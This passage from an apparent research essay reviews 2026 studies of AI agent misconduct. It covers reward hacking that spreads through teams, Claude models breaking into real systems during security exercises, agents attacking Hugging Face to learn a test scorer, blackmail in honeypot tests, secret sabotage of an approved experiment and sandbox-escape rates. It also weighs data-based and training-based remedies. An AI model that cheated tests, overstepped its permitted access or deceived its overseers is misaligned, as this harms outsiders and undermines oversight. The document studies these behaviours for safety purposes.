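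### Cheating with no example to copy

An agent that breaks a rule may be copying an example it has just seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) separated such copying from cheating that arises without an example. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break their instructions by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

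Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams with a shared record that listed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed the tests. The figures below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
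| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% |

The 33% is the most relevant figure for the argument because those agents had no teammate's cheat to copy, although they had certainly seen cheating in their pretraining text. Vaid traced the difference between 7% and 33% to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

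One explanation is that agents learned from the sentence what counted as success, and some looked for the most effective way to achieve it. Vaid prefers the explanation that agents took the sentence as permission. Acceptance normally means both that the work earned credit and that somebody approved of it, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. A smaller result fits the first one better. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the tests, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Nobody had given them permission or shown them a cheat, but they had learned that honest work wouldn't pass.

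Copying had a much larger effect. Vaid had predicted that an accepted cheat would spread, because language models learn from human text and reproduce the human tendency to go along with a group. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when the record marked it as rejected or gave it no label, but most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a method, since a teammate's cheat showed them code that could pass the faulty test, which honest code always failed.

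Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation remaining in view. The models' weights did not change during the experiment.

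### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Staged tests last minutes or hours and harm nobody, but in 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

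At first, Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of the simulation. After a closer investigation, it diagnosed biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions, and recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm.

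The incident that concerned the company most involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The researchers later showed each piece of evidence from that run to separate copies of the same model, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so during the task.

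The researchers used resampling to find out what had influenced the model's decisions. They edited what the model could see at a chosen point in the record, then reran it many times from there. In one test, they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to releasing the software. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the release stayed at about 45%.

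The model stopped reliably only when told plainly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of reruns. If it had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real, casting doubt on that belief should have made it more cautious. The model also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers said its operators wouldn't read the answer, up from 13% otherwise.

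The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to leave other systems alone was the last thing it saw, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 went wrong for a different reason. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never checked whether it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already identified it as real. It continued to access the company's system in about 69% of unedited reruns. The rate fell to 23% after a notice that access wasn't permitted, and to zero after an explicit note in the instructions.

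The other two models showed some willingness to stop. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the exercise automatically shut the target down. When researchers reran the exercise from that point and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a system it assumed was part of the exercise. As with the Gemini models, a working way to give up might have prevented some of the harm.

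The argument predicts something close to recklessness in an agent that compares means by their results and has too little motive to reject harmful ones. Biased reasoning fits the argument less well, because a planner with no objection to harming outsiders wouldn't need to persuade itself that they were imaginary. The excuses suggest that Mythos 5 had learned some objection to causing harm but reasoned its way around it, though they could also be imitations of the excuses people make.

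Reinforcement learning might have produced the excuses by rewarding models for finishing tasks they should have abandoned. Anthropic looked for milder cases in its training records, such as a model arguing that a forbidden step was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it. In Mythos 5's training, the share of episodes with such reasoning fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. For the other models, it fell or stayed roughly level. This counts against the idea that training steadily rewarded biased reasoning, though Anthropic says it is unclear how closely these mild cases relate to the serious one. Anthropic found no single cause, but reports that further training on respecting boundaries reduced the problem.

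There is better evidence that learning to cheat can contribute to serious misconduct. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. None of the eight Claude models in the comparison carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

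### The motive behind the Hugging Face attack

Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated why the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) inferred that the agents mainly wanted to learn how a security test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they wanted to find out how to get a passing score anyway. Early reports had said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test.

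The investigators also report that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Their conduct fits the argument's account of instrumental reasoning unusually well, because they harmed an outsider as a step towards a score. It also shows that an agent can recognise an act as unethical and still do it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. But wanting to help peers isn't part of the argument, and it looks more like something the models learned from people.

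### Whether more capable models behave worse

According to the strong conclusion from the first section, an AI will use unethical means once it is capable enough. If so, stronger models should generally behave worse than weaker ones in the same test. Comparing rates across studies would be misleading because the studies measure different acts under different pressures.

The longest comparison comes from Anthropic, which tested eight models in two simulated scenarios based on the real incidents. One was a security exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. There, the researchers counted severely harmful acts, such as breaking into an outsider's system, deceiving a person or faking an identity. In the other scenario, agents could finish ordinary programming tasks only by testing or crossing the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The table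 lists the models roughly in order of release.

| Claude model | Severe harm in security exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The three later models don't fit the trend in the first five results, which suggested that severe harm rises with capability. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of the group, yet it caused severe harm in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5, and never tried to leave the sandbox. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, but a difference of that size is hard to dismiss. However, Anthropic changed its training between the two models, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of capability alone.

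The other studies don't show a clear trend with capability either. In *Instrumental Choices*, the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts at almost the same rate, while GPT-5.5 took none. In Vaid's study, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1, from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Li and colleagues found no link between a model's performance and its share of misaligned emails (see the first section).

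These rates combine ability with willingness. A simple way to separate them is

rate of misconduct = P(able to do it) × P(does it, if able)

Suppose a weak model can cheat in a certain way in 20% of runs and does so in half of those, so it cheats in 10% of all runs. A stronger model that can cheat in 90% of runs, and is equally willing, cheats in 45%. If the stronger model instead cheats in only one in twenty of the runs where it can, its overall rate is 4.5%, and it looks better than the weak model. A weak model with a low rate may therefore be willing to cheat but usually unable to, and this willingness becomes visible only when the model improves.

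Some of the studies reduce this problem by making the misconduct easy. *Instrumental Choices* gave agents working tools for the shortcuts. Anthropic deliberately used simple weaknesses in its version of the Hugging Face attack, so that not exploiting them would reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 5.5 could also see working examples of the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it evidently understood the fault.

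But a model's willingness to cheat varies with the situation. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating from about 6% to 44% without showing agents how to cheat. Changing the setting can even reverse which models cheat more. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Hu and colleagues note, however, that a model may copy few hacks because it finds them hard to write.

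Current evidence doesn't support the claim that models become more willing to misbehave as they become more capable. But the comparisons cover a narrow range, since most of the models come from the same year, and developers were trying to improve the models' conduct throughout. Greater capability does seem to make a model more dangerous if it is equally willing to misbehave. Mythos 5 kept going through repeated setbacks for nearly 1,900 actions, and a less capable model would probably have failed long before it harmed anyone.

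### Whether staged tests exaggerate

Researchers who design a test to provoke misconduct will usually find some. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say they searched through simulated workplaces for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models. They advise against using their failure rates to rank models, because a model with a low rate may not have met the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

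In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at a fictional AI laboratory and objected to an experiment its colleagues had approved. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered the experiment so that the experiment would have no effect, and in another 8 it interfered openly. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered in secret. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test, which it did more often than any other model. The case is also only loosely related to the argument about effective means, because the agent was working against its assigned goal.

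Another of their scenarios is closer. A founder who was closing down his company with GPT-5.5's help asked it to remove a $35,000 payment to himself from a file of company assets. It did so, and also left the payment out of a reply it wrote to an investor. It refused only when he wanted to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. But the founder had suggested these means himself, so the model was complying with him rather than finding the most effective fraud.

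A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In every run of Anthropic's security exercise that involved severe harm, the model stated, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The automated auditor running the exercise was also trying to draw out misconduct, so the company thinks the rates are probably too high. Suspicion can also reduce misconduct. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs out of 1,680 in which a model clearly recognised that it might be in a test, and in 10 of them it didn't take the shortcut. In one of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test.

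Real incidents answer part of this objection. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintained open-source software rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reconsider. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covers the findings of OpenAI and two independent organisations on the July attack on Hugging Face. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

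These cases show that agents sometimes use harmful means against real people and companies, but they don't show that the rates in staged tests are realistic. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. Those four happened in exercises that told the models to attack something and lacked the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products. Anthropic thinks similar conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. A rate of 82% in a scenario built to provoke misconduct is therefore a poor estimate of how often the shop owner's agent will cheat a customer.

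It would be equally wrong to dismiss harmful conduct because the model believed it was in a test. In the real incident, Mythos 5 also said it was in a test, but it was wrong, and other organisations bore the consequences. Many of its training tasks had used simulated websites, and Anthropic suggests that this may have made models tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. An agent with that habit could harm real people while assuming it was still in training.

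## The rival explanation that misconduct is copied from the data

Much of the misconduct in the last section looked human. One vending machine agent accused a partner in its cartel of declaring war, and Claude Mythos 5 made excuses while its software ran on other organisations' systems. According to the rival explanation, this conduct looked human because the models copied it from their training data, which is full of human writing about swindlers, blackmailers and treacherous machines. If this is right, cleaner or better data would prevent most of it.

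A model could copy misconduct from its data without repeating any scene it has read. To predict the next line of a story about an AI facing shutdown, it needs some idea of what such an AI is like, and it can apply the same idea when managing an email account or a shop. If the model commits a fraud it never read about, that is therefore poor evidence against copying, because it may have copied a dishonest character and worked out the details itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls one form of this "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which models that read about misbehaving AI come to behave like it.

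Taken alone, each explanation predicts something different when developers change the training.

| Change in training | If models copy misconduct | If misconduct comes from searching for effective means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove accounts of misconduct | Misconduct becomes rare | It falls less, because a capable agent can work it out again |
| Add examples of good conduct | Misconduct becomes rare, even in new situations | It falls only if the examples give the agent a motive that survives temptation |
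| Continue reinforcement learning | Misconduct stays near the level the text set | It rises wherever it earns more reward |

Adding good examples is a weak test, because the fourth premise allows that clean training sometimes gives an agent a motive against fraud.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4 models included honeypot scenarios, staged situations that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests. It reads in an organisation's emails that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

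Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses about the cause:

- The training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally encouraged this.
- Other training, such as training for greater capability, had generalised badly.
- Safety training had a gap, and Claude filled it with what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI.

The researchers now think the misbehavior came largely from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training at the time consisted of chat, while the test gave Claude tools and let it act. They suggest that Claude took the unfamiliar prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as the AI in such a story would. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model was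 copying a character, since a new name doesn't change what sabotage would achieve.

The evidence against the other two hypotheses is weaker. Reinforcement learning improved conduct in every version of a smaller model that was tested, including one without special preparation. But this training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. If rewards for finishing coding tasks had taught Claude 4 to use any means to succeed, the experiment would not have detected it.

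The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model refused to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. Across three honeypot tests, covering blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

To get better answers, the researchers added instructions while the model was writing, such as that it was deeply opposed to deception, and deleted them before training. (The perfect-labels experiment did the same with a prompt that encouraged cheating, and the trained model cheated more.) The model refused to misbehave in both the old and new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often discussed its ethical obligations instead of ignoring the opportunity. Training on these answers cut misconduct to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data cut it to about 1%.

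The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and it contained no honeypots. In one, a security specialist at a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attackers are moving faster than the staff. Claude asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests ways to speed up approval, and declines to pick the new limit itself. Three million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of refusals. The most important step in preparing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misconduct was 19%.

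If models simply imitated the conduct in their data, training on 10,000 refusals of nearly the same temptation should have worked better than training on advice about power grids. It worked much worse. This supports the fourth premise, since examples of good conduct turned out to be a poor way to make a model continue that conduct. But training on other clean data did have a benefit that held up in unfamiliar situations, as defenders of the rival view would hope.

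The models' own explanations don't show whether their misconduct was copied from the training data. One model that chose blackmail described using the affair against Kyle as "the most effective approach". That is instrumental reasoning, but the model could have picked it up from thrillers, where blackmailers reason the same way.

Stories provide better evidence for copying. Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on fiction about AIs behaving admirably, together with articles, podcast transcripts and similar documents about the constitution. The stories were not about blackmail, yet a large, well-constructed set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as they added more.

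Reading a story doesn't change what an agent would gain from blackmail, so an agent that cared only about its payoff shouldn't have changed its behavior. But many of the stories also explained why the AI acted as it did. The model may have copied a nicer character or acquired better motives, and I am not sure the two differ much in a language model.

These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it. Under the argument about effective means, such training should cause the most trouble. They also warn against training directly on the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus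 4.5.

### What a model reads about AI

Kutasov and colleagues started from models already trained on an entire ordinary pretraining corpus. Tice and colleagues instead pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only what the text contained about AI.

They then described thousands of situations to each model and asked which of two actions an AI assistant would take. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The bad action always offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or survival. The researchers had added documents about similar situations to the training text for only some of the questions.

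| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misconduct, as the rival explanation predicts. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it far more, although they made up only about 1% of the text. Many of these documents described an AI that considered a bad action and rejected it.

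A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. These small models may have learned little about how an AI would act until they were trained on the added documents. The filter removed only discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other non-human minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It left in accounts of human fraud and blackmail, so the remaining bad choices could still come from copying people.

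The benefit of the good documents survived ordinary fine-tuning for chat and safety. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, which simple copying doesn't predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

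OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

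On the two-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On most of the chat tests, the two copies trained on extra documents behaved about equally well. In tests of agents, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly. The text about AI in the models' training data therefore made little difference in the tests that most resemble real work.

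Conduct also improved during reinforcement learning in every chat test except blackmail. Under the argument about effective means, misconduct should increase only where training rewards it, and these tasks may have offered few opportunities for it. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the documents lasted, perhaps because the later training also encouraged good conduct.

### The same examples with different reasons

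Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model reads about its "model spec", a developer's description of how the model should behave. One copy of a small Llama model read that its preferences about cheese came from valuing affordable things, and another read that they came from valuing American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

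The shop's owner couldn't tell from her clerk's record why he behaved honestly. Here, the developers gave the model the reasons, in spec documents, before the example conversations. This also reduced misconduct in a set of tests where an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on both the documents and the conversations cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on example conversations with written reasoning left it at 48% and 14%, respectively. With many more examples, these conversations alone worked almost as well as the combination in Qwen3-32B.

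The researchers also compared specs. When Qwen2.5-32B had learned from a spec that gave only rules, it had a 20% rate of reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harmful actions. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Spec documents may not always be necessary, though. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (McDougall, Conmy and Nanda, 2026) reports that chat fine-tuning gave Gemini 3 Flash positive traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

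*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that reasons learned from documents can be fragile. In its main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter that shares out the work among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. The crew the charter favours costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest on average.

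Researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheaper crew. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

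The model with those 164 examples retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. But it broke the charter more often as the approved crew became more expensive, while price had almost no effect on the model without those examples. By the payoff test, it had started breaking the charter as a means of saving money.

However, the effect isn't specific to profit. In the reversed experiment, a model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time when 2% of examples favoured the charter. In both directions, a few explicit examples outweighed many documents, which looks more like learning from data than a search for the best payoff. Choosing a cheap crew also isn't misconduct, and a model's commitment to an invented charter may be weaker than its objection to blackmail.

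Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning, using a different model that had read documents about the charter. The documents had raised its use of the charter by 34 percentage points with examples, but raised it by only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. When the model reasoned before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

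### A few cheats among thousands of solutions

An experiment tests the rival view more directly when a loophole lets a model earn as much by cheating as by honest work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 23 from 3, 5 and 8 with 3 × 5 + 8. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It earns the reward whenever the test passes.

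Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat. The other two learned to cheat even though they had seen no examples of cheating in this task.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six honest models on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They used only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but reinforcement learning changed that within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

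When the researchers removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model stayed almost completely honest throughout the same reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, and cheating would have earned it reward on the rest because the loophole was still open. This is the strongest evidence for the rival view in any of these experiments.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test so that any answer passed, a trick that had appeared in o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that cheated without such examples, changed the target to a number it could reach. The 7B model seems to have copied its method, while the 3B model seems to have found its own by trial and error, though their difference in size might also explain why the methods differ.

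Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to rewrite a test by copying its training data, but it then cheated in a different way in a new setting. The researchers gave it ordinary programming problems on which it could see some of the tests. Before the training, about 3% of its solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, mostly with the expected answers written into the code. Afterwards the figure was 38%.

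All eight models had pretrained on human writing, so none was trained on clean text in the strict sense. A developer who cleaned all the text would also still reward many wrong answers. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined a public collection of software tasks for reinforcement learning. Even after they removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct work, at least 26% of the distinct solutions that passed were wrong. Most of these may have been honest errors, and training with better tests that caught a quarter of them made no detectable difference to the model's coding skill.

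### Removing facts and removing dispositions

Filtering works well for some kinds of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text without material relevant to biological weapons. Its stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents by dropping any that contained at least two terms from a list. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to further training on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

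But the filtered models regained the ability when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. The researchers point out that an agent with a search tool could look up such information.

They suggest a reason why filtering works for dangerous knowledge but has had mixed results with toxic or harmful behaviour. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a model that never sees them won't know it. A disposition, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. They cite two studies in which models trained on text without toxic material were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour, even after safety training.

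The shop agent's lies are more like the disposition. The agent could work out the value of a false quote from honest ones, whereas nobody could work out from general knowledge which mutation makes a particular virus spread through the air. Preventing the agent from doing so would mean removing the facts about haggling that make it useful. Developers could remove accounts of famous frauds, but an email from the shop next door suggesting a price of $3 would supply the idea again, much as the abstracts did.

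Removing bad text can also make bad behaviour harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text. They added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts, up to 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text, as the rival explanation predicts, but they were also better at recognising toxicity.

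The researchers then looked for the pattern of internal activity that marks toxic text and steered the models away from it as they generated text. After this correction, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, although with the strongest correction, toxicity rose again at the highest shares of 4chan text in the training data. The likely explanation is that more examples of toxic text make a model's representation of toxicity more distinct from unrelated ideas, so correcting it has fewer side effects.

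An insult isn't a means to an end, so the experiment is weak evidence about fraud. The bad text also helped only because someone corrected the model afterwards. But the result agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that documents about an AI rejecting bad actions did more good than removing discussion of AI. Defenders of the rival view often treat cleaner data and better data as the same remedy. On this evidence, teaching a model about misconduct well works better than keeping it ignorant, and the text needed to teach it would not count as clean under the strict definition.

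### How copying and searching combine

The two explanations mostly concern different steps. In reinforcement learning, a model has to try a cheat before the reward can strengthen it. If it cheats with probability q on each answer, the chance that it tries at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If training involves 20,000 answers, a model that cheats once in a thousand answers is almost certain to cheat at least once. A model that cheats once in a million has only about a 2% chance of doing so, so the reward for cheating will probably never affect it.

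A model's training data helps to set q, and the reward then determines whether cheating becomes more common. This would explain why fewer than 200 examples of cheating could matter so much in Countdown-Code. They made almost no visible difference to the models' behaviour at first, but they may have made the first few attempts at cheating much more likely, and reinforcement learning then amplified the behaviour. On this account, removing bad examples is well worth doing, but it protects a model only until the model finds the cheat on its own.

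A more capable model is more likely to think of misconduct on its own. An agent that understands that its reward depends on a test, and that it can edit the test, doesn't need an example to see the opportunity. Greater capability could therefore raise q again after clean data had lowered it, unless training had also given the agent a reason to refuse. Kutasov and colleagues' results are encouraging evidence that training can supply such a reason, but Baines and colleagues' results suggest that a small number of later examples can undo that training.

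Copying also doesn't explain where the misconduct in the data came from. Accounts of fraud exist because people discovered that fraud can benefit them. Khalifa and colleagues' models copied their cheats from o4-mini, which cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a correct solution. It may have learned this from human programmers, but the first person to fake a test must have done so because it worked.

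The rival view is right that data strongly affects how models behave, and it probably explains the blackmail better than a search for effective means does. The case that better data would prevent misconduct is less convincing. The largest improvements came in tests where later training hadn't rewarded misconduct, and the clearest success with an open loophole involved one model and one arithmetic puzzle.

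To separate the explanations properly, researchers would have to pretrain a capable model without accounts of human or AI misconduct, then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks where exploiting a loophole earns reward. This would be expensive. Tice and colleagues' models each took about 20,000 hours of processing on high-end chips, and none was capable enough to run a shop.

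## Training and objectives that make the means count

The shop agent's developers need a way to keep it from lying for profit, whether it copies fraud from its training data or works it out itself. Besides teaching it ethical reasons, as in the last section, they can penalize wrongdoing, forbid certain acts, limit how hard it searches for the best plan, or judge how it gets its results.

### A fine that costs less than honesty

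The simplest change is to subtract a cost from the score whenever the agent does something wrong. Suppose a lie to a wholesaler gains the shop $20, the fine for lying is $100, and the owner detects one lie in ten. The average profit from a lie is

20 − 0.10 × 100 = $10

so lying still pays. To deter it, the owner would have to raise the fine above $200 or detect more than one lie in five.

Better detection gives the agent a reason to hide its lies. If the owner detects 30% of them, a plain lie loses $10 on average. But if the agent can spend $5 to delete the relevant emails and bring detection back down to 10%, lying and deleting the emails earns 20 − 5 − 10 = $5, which makes it the best plan. A much larger fine would deter lying with or without the cover-up, but, as with the coding monitor earlier, it would also make false accusations more expensive.

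Even with perfect detection, a fine deters a wrong only if it exceeds the gain. In the earlier haggling example, inventing a quote of $0.70 saved $200 more than reporting the best real one. An agent fined $100 for every lie would still tell that lie and keep the other $100. A fine is reasonable for something like a late delivery, where the owner may be happy to compensate a customer when the delay saves more than it costs. For fraud, it means that any fraud is acceptable if the profit is large enough. A fine equal to the full harm would stop frauds that do more harm than good, but it would still allow the rest, even though the wholesaler never agreed to be deceived in exchange for money.

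### Ruling an act out

A constraint removes some plans from the comparison instead of making them more expensive:

choose the plan m with the highest S(m), subject to H(m) ≤ ε

S(m) is still the balance. H(m) measures the wrongdoing in the plan, and ε is the most wrongdoing the developers will allow. If ε is zero, no plan that involves wrongdoing is allowed, however profitable it is.

Training often enforces a constraint through a penalty with an adjustable price, λ:

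score = S − λ × (H − ε)

*IR$^3$* (2026) proposes two ways to correct language models that have learned to reward hack. Both start by separating the learned reward into a clean part and a part that favours hacking. Developers can then subtract the second part at a fixed rate, or set a ceiling on its average, with a penalty rate, λ, that rises when hacking exceeds the ceiling and falls when it doesn't. If a lie gains $200, a fixed penalty of $100 won't deter it. If λ starts at $100 under a ceiling instead, the agent's lies push hacking above the ceiling, and λ rises until lying no longer pays.

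But a ceiling on an average still allows some violations. Suppose the shop's ceiling lets the agent refuse 1% of valid refund claims. An agent with 300 claims can refuse three, and it will do best by refusing the three largest. Lowering the ceiling to zero would rule out almost every email, because almost any email has some chance of misleading somebody. An absolute ban works only for acts that the developers can define and list, such as stating a price that no supplier has offered. An agent pursuing the same result will then look for the nearest act they left out.

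### What people ask for when they set a goal

The owner may also prefer not to list them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could cheat through a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The real rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

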